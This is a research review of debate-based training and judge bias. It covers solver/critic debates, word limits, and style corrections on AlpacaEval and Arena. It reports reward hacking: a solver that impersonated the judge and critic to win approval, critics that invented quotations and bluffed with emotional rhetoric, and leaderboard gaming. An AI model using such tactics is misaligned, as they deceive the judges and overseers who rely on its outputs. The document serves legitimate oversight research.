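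The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. It was instructed to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic might attack correct solutions. The solver's reward was its share r of the judge's votes, and the critic's was 1 − r. Under this constant-sum reward, the critic gained as much by persuading the judge to reject a right answer as by exposing a wrong one.

The critic's usual instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Instructions never to concede led to the same behaviour.

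In different runs, the critic could write up to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and a penalty enforced it. For a critique of w words under a limit of L, the critic's reward was

(1 − r) − c × max(0, w − L),

where c is the penalty for each extra word. The limit also covered rebuttals, in runs that had them, but not the solution itself.

Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in early runs without a word limit, where the critic won almost every debate. A made-up example shows why it is harmful for the critic to win too often. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject half of all right answers and four fifths of wrong ones. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.5 and wrong ones 0.2, so the solver learns to give right answers. If the critic wins every time, both get zero reward and training no longer favors right answers.

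The researchers think the critic has a natural advantage because it sees the solution first and can adapt its attack. The word limit applies only to the critic, so it handicaps the stronger side rather than holding both debaters to the same standard of plainness.

### Accuracy and the judge's verdicts

The researchers compared debate with two other ways of rewarding the solver. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, called a verifiable reward, software compared the final answer with the known answer.

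| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and an answer key. The two-point gain is small. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate was really better, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

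The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. A developer who has no answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and stop there, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

To find out whether the judge was being fooled, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

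MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepted, TN the wrong answers it rejected, FP the wrong answers it accepted, and FN the right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 60 of these and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is correct 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.52. A judge that accepts all 70 and 27 of the wrong ones is correct 73% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.27 because it accepts almost every answer.

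The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. However, the debaters may have stopped improving well before the end. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, they found no consistent improvement on either side after about 40% of the run. The judge might have done worse against debaters that kept improving.

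### What the solver learned without a critic

In one sample problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver counted the 128 combinations of earlier letters that could still be on the pile and assumed that letter 9 would come next. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may receive it partway through the afternoon. The correct answer is 704.

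After giving its reasoning, the solver added approving comments in the names of the judge and an absent critic, and the judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions impersonated another participant in this way, and by 60% almost all did. Over the run, the judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Tricks like this probably spread so widely because they work on any problem. When the researchers trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, its gains under verifiable rewards carried over much less well to new problems. Gains under the judge's rewards were less affected, so learning to convince the judge apparently generalised more easily than learning mathematics.

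Adding a critic largely got rid of the impersonation. The solver still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

### Tricks that survived the word limit

Some of the critic's short arguments were the kind debate is meant to produce. In one case, the solver had minimised an expression by using a boundary value. The critic explained in about 75 words that no permitted numbers reach that value. The judge checked this and ruled against the solver.

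Other critiques were much worse. Kenton and colleagues write that the critic used bold type and capitals, and demanded a verdict against the solver because of some "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". It became more aggressive when it had 150 words. It also complained about ambiguities in how problems were worded, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints won some votes but rarely a majority.

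The researchers also ran debates with a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely saying that the solver had misread the problem.

DeepMind did not try neutral rewriting or quotation checks, but their likely effects on these exploits are fairly clear:

| Exploit | Who used it | Would neutral rewriting remove it? | Would a quotation check catch it? |
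|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type, capitals and words like "irrefutable" | Critic, and solver in rebuttals | Yes | No |
| Accusations about the opponent's conduct | Solver in rebuttals | Mostly | No |
| Invented quotations | Critic, with the weakened judge | No | Yes |
| False claims that the solver misread the problem | Critic, with the weakened judge | No | Only if they rest on a false quotation |
| Complaints about ambiguous wording | Critic | No | No |
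| Bluffs about errors that do not exist | Critic | No | No |
| Unjustified shortcuts | Solver | No | No |

The exploits that neither remedy would stop are claims about the mathematics, so they count as content. One sample bluff is entirely calm in tone, so a rewriter would have had almost nothing to change. The solver had correctly found two values of x that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic objected that the solver had handled the case of a zero first term inconsistently, and so had not shown that there were no other values.

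The standard judge redid the algebra and rejected this objection, while the weakened judge was easily swayed by bluffs in general. Being able to check the work therefore seems to have protected the judge more than the word limit did. A calculator or an algebra checker could also catch some bluffs, but nobody had access to one under the rules.

Complaints about ambiguity are hard to ban because some are justified. For example, a problem may have a different answer if complex numbers are allowed, and an honest critic should be able to say so.

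### Rebuttals and dishonest critics

When the solver could reply to the critique, the weakened judge's MCC stayed higher than with a critique alone, and the solver became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debates with the standard judge. The solver's replies helped even though they used capitals and accusations too. With the standard judge, a rebuttal gave no benefit in early experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied debate without training, and its companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, similarly reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

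In one experiment, the researchers told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted them. But the solver soon stopped following its instructions and solved the problems properly, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without these instructions.

This fits the reason Kenton and colleagues give for tolerating a critic that lies. They plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training, and they compare the critic to a motivated defence lawyer looking for every weakness. On this view, rhetoric in the critique is acceptable as long as right answers are still rewarded more than wrong ones. But anyone who read the debates, for example to decide whether to trust an answer, would still be exposed to the critic's bluffs.

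### What the limit may have cost

Kenton and colleagues believe the word limit also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. If so, the judge may miss flaws that a longer critique would have made clear. The researchers call for ways of balancing the debate that leave more room for explanation.

Google DeepMind did not measure how much word limits hinder honest explanation. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peak accuracy, which suggests that an extra hundred words made little difference on these problems. This may be because a single bad step often ruins a competition solution and can be pointed out in a few words, or because the extra words helped honest explanation and aggressive rhetoric about equally. An error spread across a long research report would be a harder test of short limits.

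Another experiment suggests that explaining the truth to this judge was difficult in any case. The researchers trained the critic on fixed solutions with access to the right answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that its verdicts were too hard to change.

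### Solutions in short numbered steps

In a setup without a critic, the researchers also tried restricting the solution's format. They told the solver to write numbered steps, each under a character limit, and penalised violations. They hoped the judge would find small steps easier to check one at a time.

This did worse than ordinary solutions without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, and the judge's verdicts eventually became less reliable. The researchers speculate that following the format took up capacity the model needed for mathematics. This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because the solver could still reason privately in any format. Alternatively, a tidy list of steps may make a wrong solution look as if someone has already checked it. The researchers did not study these transcripts in detail, so neither explanation has much support.

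The result does not show that OpenAI's short claims would fail, because OpenAI's rules relied on an opponent who could pick out a false claim and make it the subject of the next round. Nobody challenged the numbered steps.

Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred also failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one look less convincing.

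### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that work, the solver also became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable as the critic learned to make spurious objections.

The critic condemned solutions in strong, emotional language whether or not they were right, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Accuracy probably kept rising because the judge was still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

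Wells and colleagues used a smaller model than DeepMind did, Qwen3 30B, and an easier set of problems, most of which the model could already solve. To leave room for improvement, they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words. They set no special limit for critiques, which could be several times as long as DeepMind's. DeepMind's word limit on critiques may explain why its judge held up better, but so may its harder problems or stronger models. Separating these explanations would require a comparison that changed only the word limit.

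### Choosing the best of several arguments

In "Debate with self play best of n optimization", Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored the results.

The strength of the selection is easy to adjust. If the judge ranks N arguments from worst (1) to best (N), best-of-n selection picks the one with rank k with probability

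(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 arguments, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers could apply this pressure to the solver, the critic or both.

The experiments used 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge scored highly reduced accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most persuasive critiques made almost no further difference. A later analysis found that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, not from finding the most damaging one.

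In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. This suggests that ordinary critiques are not good enough. If they were, developers could avoid training a critic to persuade and would have less rhetoric to remove. A solver under long training may learn to get past a fixed critic, while choosing among ten or twenty answers puts much less pressure on the critic. Arcadia Alignment also says that a trained critic may become useful only once the solver has begun to exploit an untrained one.

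One of its examples shows how a persuasive critique can be wrong in detail. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. The critic tested the formula on a tree with a centre and two outer points, starting from the centre. According to its critique, the formula gave 6 and the right answer was 4. The judge then gave the program no chance of being correct. The program was wrong, but the right answer is 5. The first move reaches one outer point, and each later attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average. Neither a neutral rewrite nor a quotation check would have corrected the critic's number.

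### Stronger judges can be misled too

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a strong enough judge might make strict limits unnecessary. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model's scores as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. Some judges reasoned before scoring, while others scored immediately. They then trained other models, without a critic, to get high scores from the smaller judges.

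Models trained on immediate scores showed ordinary reward hacking. Their scores from the training judge rose while their scores from the large model eventually fell. Models trained on the reasoning judges' scores also did very well with the large model, but the researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to mislead it. The same kind of answer also misled a different judge used in a public benchmark.

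After training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the large model to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers. That test did little to predict how differently they would behave once other models were learning from their scores.

The result also complicates DeepMind's plans for tasks without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues propose using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the key. If an exploit also works on that judge, its scores will rise along with the training judge's, and the developers will see no sign of a problem.

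## Correcting comparisons for length and formatting by statistics

Style control adjusts the overall scores after judging and leaves the texts and verdicts unchanged, whereas word limits and neutral rewriting change what the judge reads. The two best-known versions come from leaderboards that rank language models by how often a judge prefers their answers. The judge is a model on one leaderboard and the public on the other.

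### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A model judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

The original designers did not correct for length, because people had shown similar preferences in the data they analysed. But once developers began competing on the leaderboard, it became clear that a model could gain a lot just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

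P(tested model wins) = σ[(θₘ − θ₀) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) × γₓ]

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and positive numbers favour the tested model. The number inside the brackets is called the log odds, and it has three parts:

- **Model:** θₘ − θ₀ is the difference in general strength between the tested model m and the baseline.
- **Length:** d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. Going from equal length to one standard deviation longer adds 0.76, but going from two to three adds only 0.03. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length.
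- **Instruction:** γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ₀ allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the remaining probabilities over all instructions. As with an ordinary win rate, a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. Dividing a win rate by the length of the answers would not preserve these properties.

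### A worked example

Suppose a model wins 65% of its comparisons with the baseline, and all the instructions are equally difficult. The model's answers are longer than the baseline's by 0.5 standard deviations on half of the instructions and by 1.5 on the other half. The model wins more often on the second half, and the formula fits these results if the model term is −0.2 and φ is 1.2.

| Instructions | Extra length | Length term | Log odds | Win rate |
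|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Second half | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 71% |
| All, corrected | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 45% |

After the correction, the model narrowly loses instead of clearly winning. But it never wrote an answer as short as the baseline's, so the 45% is an extrapolation that assumes the trend between the two halves continues down to equal length.

### How well the length correction worked

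Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The instruction should not affect the score much if the score measures the model rather than its verbosity.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Corrected win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
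| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

On average, the variation between instructions fell from about 25% of a model's win rate to 10%. The correction nearly eliminated the gap between instructions for Mixtral, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap shrank only as a proportion of its score, which the correction raised.

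The researchers also compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. This made the corrected AlpacaEval the closest match to Chatbot Arena among the automatic tests that the researchers knew of in early 2024. The evidence that the correction caused the improvement was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

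Chatbot Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length, and its voters also favoured long answers. The corrected AlpacaEval score's closer match to that ranking therefore suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had favoured length more than people did, but it does not show that the corrected score is free of length bias.

### Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena began under the research organisation LMSYS, later became a company called LMArena, and now goes by Arena. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and estimates the probability that model A beats model B as σ(βₐ − βᵦ). LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in 2024, added four terms for presentation:

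P(A beats B) = σ(βₐ − βᵦ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms compare the two answers' length, markdown headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS first computes each as a relative difference, (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the amounts in the two answers, so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. It then puts the four features on a common scale. Fitting the formula to all the votes at once gives each model's strength β and the style coefficients γ. The ranking uses only the strengths.

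AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena's coefficients are the same for every model. The published values depended on which features the formula included:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

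Length mattered far more than formatting. If one unit is one standard deviation, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of otherwise even contests. An effect of this size can still change ranks a lot when models' scores are close. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same.

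The coefficient for lists more than tripled when the formula left out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list term took on some of the effect of length. Any feature in the formula can pick up the effects of a related feature that is missing from it.

### Adding emoji and tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the style controls. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was instructed to consider the style of each answer, not its subject, and sorted the answers into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive".

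In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures partly reflect model quality, because a good model that writes cheerfully would win often anyway. In the full formula, which accounts for each model's strength, the coefficients for tone ran from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. The coefficient for length was 0.238, and the one for emoji was close to zero.

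Tone is harder to measure than length. LMArena's example of a very negative answer correctly tells the user that nobody has transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. Its example of a negative answer gets a riddle wrong, giving a girl seven sisters instead of one. Two examples prove little, but they show how a tone label could also reflect whether an answer accepts a false premise or makes a mistake.

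### How Arena uses style control now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Style control seems to be the default for text, because the ranking without it has a separate page marked "no style control".

In August 2025, Arena decided to show the uncorrected ranking by default for search. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that style had different effects on search and that the company wanted to study them. A coefficient estimated from one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another. For ordinary text, LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients were fairly stable between April and July 2025.

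The same method can correct for things other than presentation. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an existing conversation. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias.

### When length carries information

These corrections rest on a causal assumption. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. Removing this path should leave the effect of the model's quality, but only if nothing missing from the formula affects both length and the verdict. The information in an answer is missing from the formula and affects both. For example, an answer that covers an important exception is longer and may also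 win because of the exception.

Suppose the judge's log odds are really θ + φL + κI, where L is the length term and I is the extra information in the answer. If information tends to grow with length, so that I is about ρL, a formula that omits I will estimate the length coefficient as φ + κρ. Setting the length term to zero then removes the reward for information as well as the reward for length.

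In the worked example, the fitted coefficient was 1.2. Suppose 0.5 of this is due to a preference for length itself and the other 0.7 to useful information. Removing only the preference for length gives a win rate of 57%. The standard correction removes the whole coefficient and gives 45%, which would wrongly rank the model below the baseline.

Soumik's tests with padded and truncated answers found both a preference for length itself and a reasonable preference for completeness. Votes on ordinary answers mix the two.

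The test with concise instructions leaves the same ambiguity. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise, its corrected win rate against its own ordinary answers was 41.9%, not 50%. The win rates alone don't show whether the correction was too weak or the concise answers were really worse because they left out useful details.

LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials. If researchers added filler to randomly chosen answers, the added length would be unrelated to how informative the original answers were. The trial would then measure how much voters prefer filler, and the correction could remove only that effect. Researchers would still be guessing that voters respond the same way to the padding that models produce by themselves.

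Waiting time may also affect votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) is a leaderboard based on votes that people cast during their own conversations with chatbots. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

People tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason before answering are also slower, and the reasoning may improve their answers. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, but applying all the corrections together put it 3rd.

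Some of that fall could be because the correction penalizes better answers. When Scale AI compared versions of Claude directly, the reasoning versions did better on difficult questions but had little advantage on easier ones, which were much more common. The correction may therefore penalize substance only slightly in everyday conversation, but more on the difficult questions where people most need help.

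### Gaming the correction

Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit their own length correction. They took answers from GPT-4 and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Since the truncated answers lost and the intact ones won, the formula attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

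Their remedy was to penalise large values of φ, so that the formula would attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% without noticeably changing the scores of ordinary models. They also tried two simpler corrections:

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with verbosity | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
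| Uncorrected | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled, with the penalty | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Raw win rate divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of the win rates for longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The best method on the first two measures was therefore easier to manipulate than one of the simpler methods. This trick did not work on the uncorrected score, but anyone could raise that score by writing longer answers.

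Developers can also raise their models' scores through features that the correction does not measure. They have a strong motive to do so. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) writes that investors now judge billions of dollars of investment by Chatbot Arena scores.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's Llama 4 tested the correction in practice in April 2025. Meta had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in the arena. After users raised questions about it, LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the downloadable version to the arena, and changed its rules.

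Style control already covered length and formatting at the time, but not emoji or tone. When LMArena added those, the full set of controls lowered the rankings of the experimental Llama model and Grok-3, which both had a strong emotional style, and raised that of the more subdued Claude 3.7. The correction moved the rankings in the expected direction, but LMArena had to notice the new style before it could measure it, and by then the models were already competing.

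Comparing the two versions of Llama 4 would be a more demanding test. If they differed only in style, a complete correction would give them roughly the same score. But customising a model can also change its abilities, so any remaining gap could be due to unmeasured differences in style or real differences in quality, and the votes alone would not be enough to tell which.

LMArena's main response was a rule about which models developers may enter, which a formula could not have replaced. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants an early place on the leaderboard must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Developers may still test several unreleased variants in private and choose which to publish. That choice works like best-of-n selection with the public as the judge, so it can favour any style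 that voters like, whether or not the formula includes it.

### Applying style control to debates

Researchers could use a similar formula to find out whether honesty wins debates for the right reasons. For debates with known answers, they could fit

P(A wins) = σ(βh + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

where h is 1 if debater A argues for the right answer and −1 if A argues for the wrong one, and the z terms compare the two sides' length, formatting, tone and so on. The coefficient β would then measure the advantage of being right when both sides present their arguments alike. If honest debaters won 65% of the time but β was close to zero, they would be winning through better presentation. Such an advantage could disappear once dishonest debaters learned to write as well.

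This is more informative than Arena's votes because the questions have known answers. Researchers could check whether longer arguments are more often right, and the h term would keep that correlation out of the length coefficient. But two arguments for the right answer can still differ in quality. If the longer one usually explains the decisive point better, the formula would count the effect of the better explanation as length bias.

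Correcting a single verdict is much harder. Suppose a judge gives the longer of two arguments a 60% chance of being right, and we estimate from past debates that its extra length adds 0.55 to the log odds. Subtracting this lowers the probability to 46%, so the other side wins. But 0.55 is an average, and this judge may have ignored length and preferred the longer argument because it answered an objection. If so, the subtraction would reverse a sound verdict.

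Such mistakes can cancel out over many comparisons. In the lease dispute, the correction removed about 20 of the polished argument's wins but could not show which 20. This is good enough for ranking models, but not for someone who needs to know whether one particular answer is right.

Training depends on individual verdicts too. Subtracting a fixed penalty for length from every reward would act as a gentle word limit. It would discourage padding, but it would also penalise an honest debater for each sentence of a necessary explanation. The coefficients would also go out of date as debaters adapted. Debaters might learn to win through a style that nobody had measured or, if the researchers kept refitting the formula to their debates, to write very short arguments whenever they expected to lose. A coefficient fitted to one judge could also be wrong for another. The 2026 judges that Lukassen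 and colleagues tested penalised padding, so a correction designed for an older judge could push a newer one's verdicts even further towards short arguments.

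## Telling and training judges to ignore presentation

Style control can only subtract a judge's average preference for certain styles from its verdicts. A judge with no such preference would be better, and the easiest way to try to get one is to tell the judge to ignore presentation.

### Instructions to judges and juries

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten language models debated policy motions. The prompt for every speech listed five judging criteria, such as quoting the opponent's exact claim before answering it, and ended with the sentence "The judge will ignore speaking style, rhetoric, and presentation."

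The verdicts were not very reliable. Six model judges voted on each debate, and they all agreed in only 38.3% of debates. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, although the researchers had tried to make the motions balanced. The researchers therefore didn't base their main findings on the verdicts. Neither figure measures the effect of the promise, because there were no debates without it.

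The criteria may also reward the mere appearance of strong evidence. They rank specific statistics and named examples with dates as the strongest evidence, but a judge that cannot look up a statistic cannot tell whether it is real, so an invented figure could earn as much credit as a real one.

Other experiments show that an instruction like this is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues told 2026 judges to ignore length, but the judges kept penalising padding. Google DeepMind told its judge to ignore persuasive language, but a solver trained without a critic still learned to win by impersonating the judge.

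People also find such instructions hard to follow. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled experiments in which mock jurors heard evidence and were then told to disregard it. The instruction did not fully remove the evidence's influence on their verdicts, though jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

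The comparison with debate is loose. Inadmissible evidence may be true and relevant, so a juror who still believes it is not necessarily reasoning badly, whereas bold type isn't evidence. But a juror knows which item to disregard, while tone is present throughout a speech. The finding about explanations might still apply to debate. A prompt could tell the judge that longer arguments in these debates are not right more often than shorter ones, instead of only telling it to ignore length.

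### Changing how the judge reaches a verdict

*Judging the Judges* recommends either normalising formatting or telling judges to disregard it, but Soumik tested neither, only changes to the judging procedure. One change makes the judge reason step by step before giving a verdict. Another asks for a verdict twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. A third makes the judge score both answers on five criteria, and a fourth combines all three.

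Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown the most. On a scale where 0 means no preference, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, so both judges still strongly preferred markdown. The combined version raised Claude Sonnet 4's score to 0.73 and barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Reasoning did not help judges ignore padding. The table compares its effect on padded answers with its effect on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

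| Judge | Preference for padding, before → after | Correct on LLMBar, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 → +0.40 | 83.5% → 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 → +0.32 | 80.0% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → +0.06 | 74.0% → 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 → +0.46 | 66.5% → 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → +0.26 | 73.4% → 76.4% |

GPT-4o went from being nearly neutral to clearly favoring padded answers. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may make the longer answer seem more thorough. On LLMBar, only Claude's improvement was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

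The combined version looked best on ordinary questions, where it raised agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But on LLMBar it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. The rule about ties probably explains much of the drop. People called about a quarter of the ordinary pairs ties, but every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. A debate about a factual question also has a better answer, so a developer who chose a remedy by its results on ordinary questions could make a debate judge worse.

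### Training on counterfactual pairs

Training can go further than a prompt because it changes the judge itself. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* uses pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive feature, so a judge that follows the feature picks the worse answer.

The researchers started with 65,000 comparisons between a better and a worse answer. They kept each better answer unchanged and had GPT-4o write more wrong answers to the same question. Each new answer contained a subtle error and emphasised a feature such as confidence, length, formatting or citations. In the dispute about the lease, the terse argument would stay unchanged, and GPT-4o would write several polished arguments that misread clause 15. GPT-4o then checked that the original answer was still better. This check eliminated 11.9% of the new material.

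The researchers trained two kinds of judge on these pairs. One writes out its reasoning and then chooses an answer. It first imitated examples of reasoning by GPT-4o, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The other gives each answer a score s without explanation. Its training minimised

L = −log[e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ⁻/τ))],

where s⁺ is the better answer's score, the sum covers all the worse answers, and τ is 0.5. Suppose the better answer scores 1 and an ordinary wrong answer scores 0. The loss is then about 0.13, so the judge has little left to learn. If a polished wrong answer also scores 1, the loss rises to 0.76, and training pushes that answer's score down.

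The researchers tested the judges on a separate set of human comparisons. For each stylistic feature, a model removed it from the better answer and added it to the worse one. "Verdicts overturned" is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes. JudgeBench is a separate test of difficult questions with clear answers.

| Judge and training | Verdicts overturned | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench |
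|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B with reasoning, ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with reasoning, counterfactual | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B scores, ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B scores, counterfactual | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B scores, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B scores, counterfactual | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

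The judges became much harder to sway, but their JudgeBench scores fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points. Results on three other general tests changed by less than three points in either direction. The drop on JudgeBench may be avoidable. When the researchers trained the Qwen scoring judge on the counterfactual pairs with an ordinary loss function, only 14.4% of its verdicts flipped, and its JudgeBench accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.1%.

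More worryingly, all three judges were more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. These judges may have learned to treat polish as a sign of error, because the wrong answers GPT-4o wrote for their training were polished. The alterations might also have made some pairs easier, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust untrained judges, was about two points less accurate on the altered pairs.

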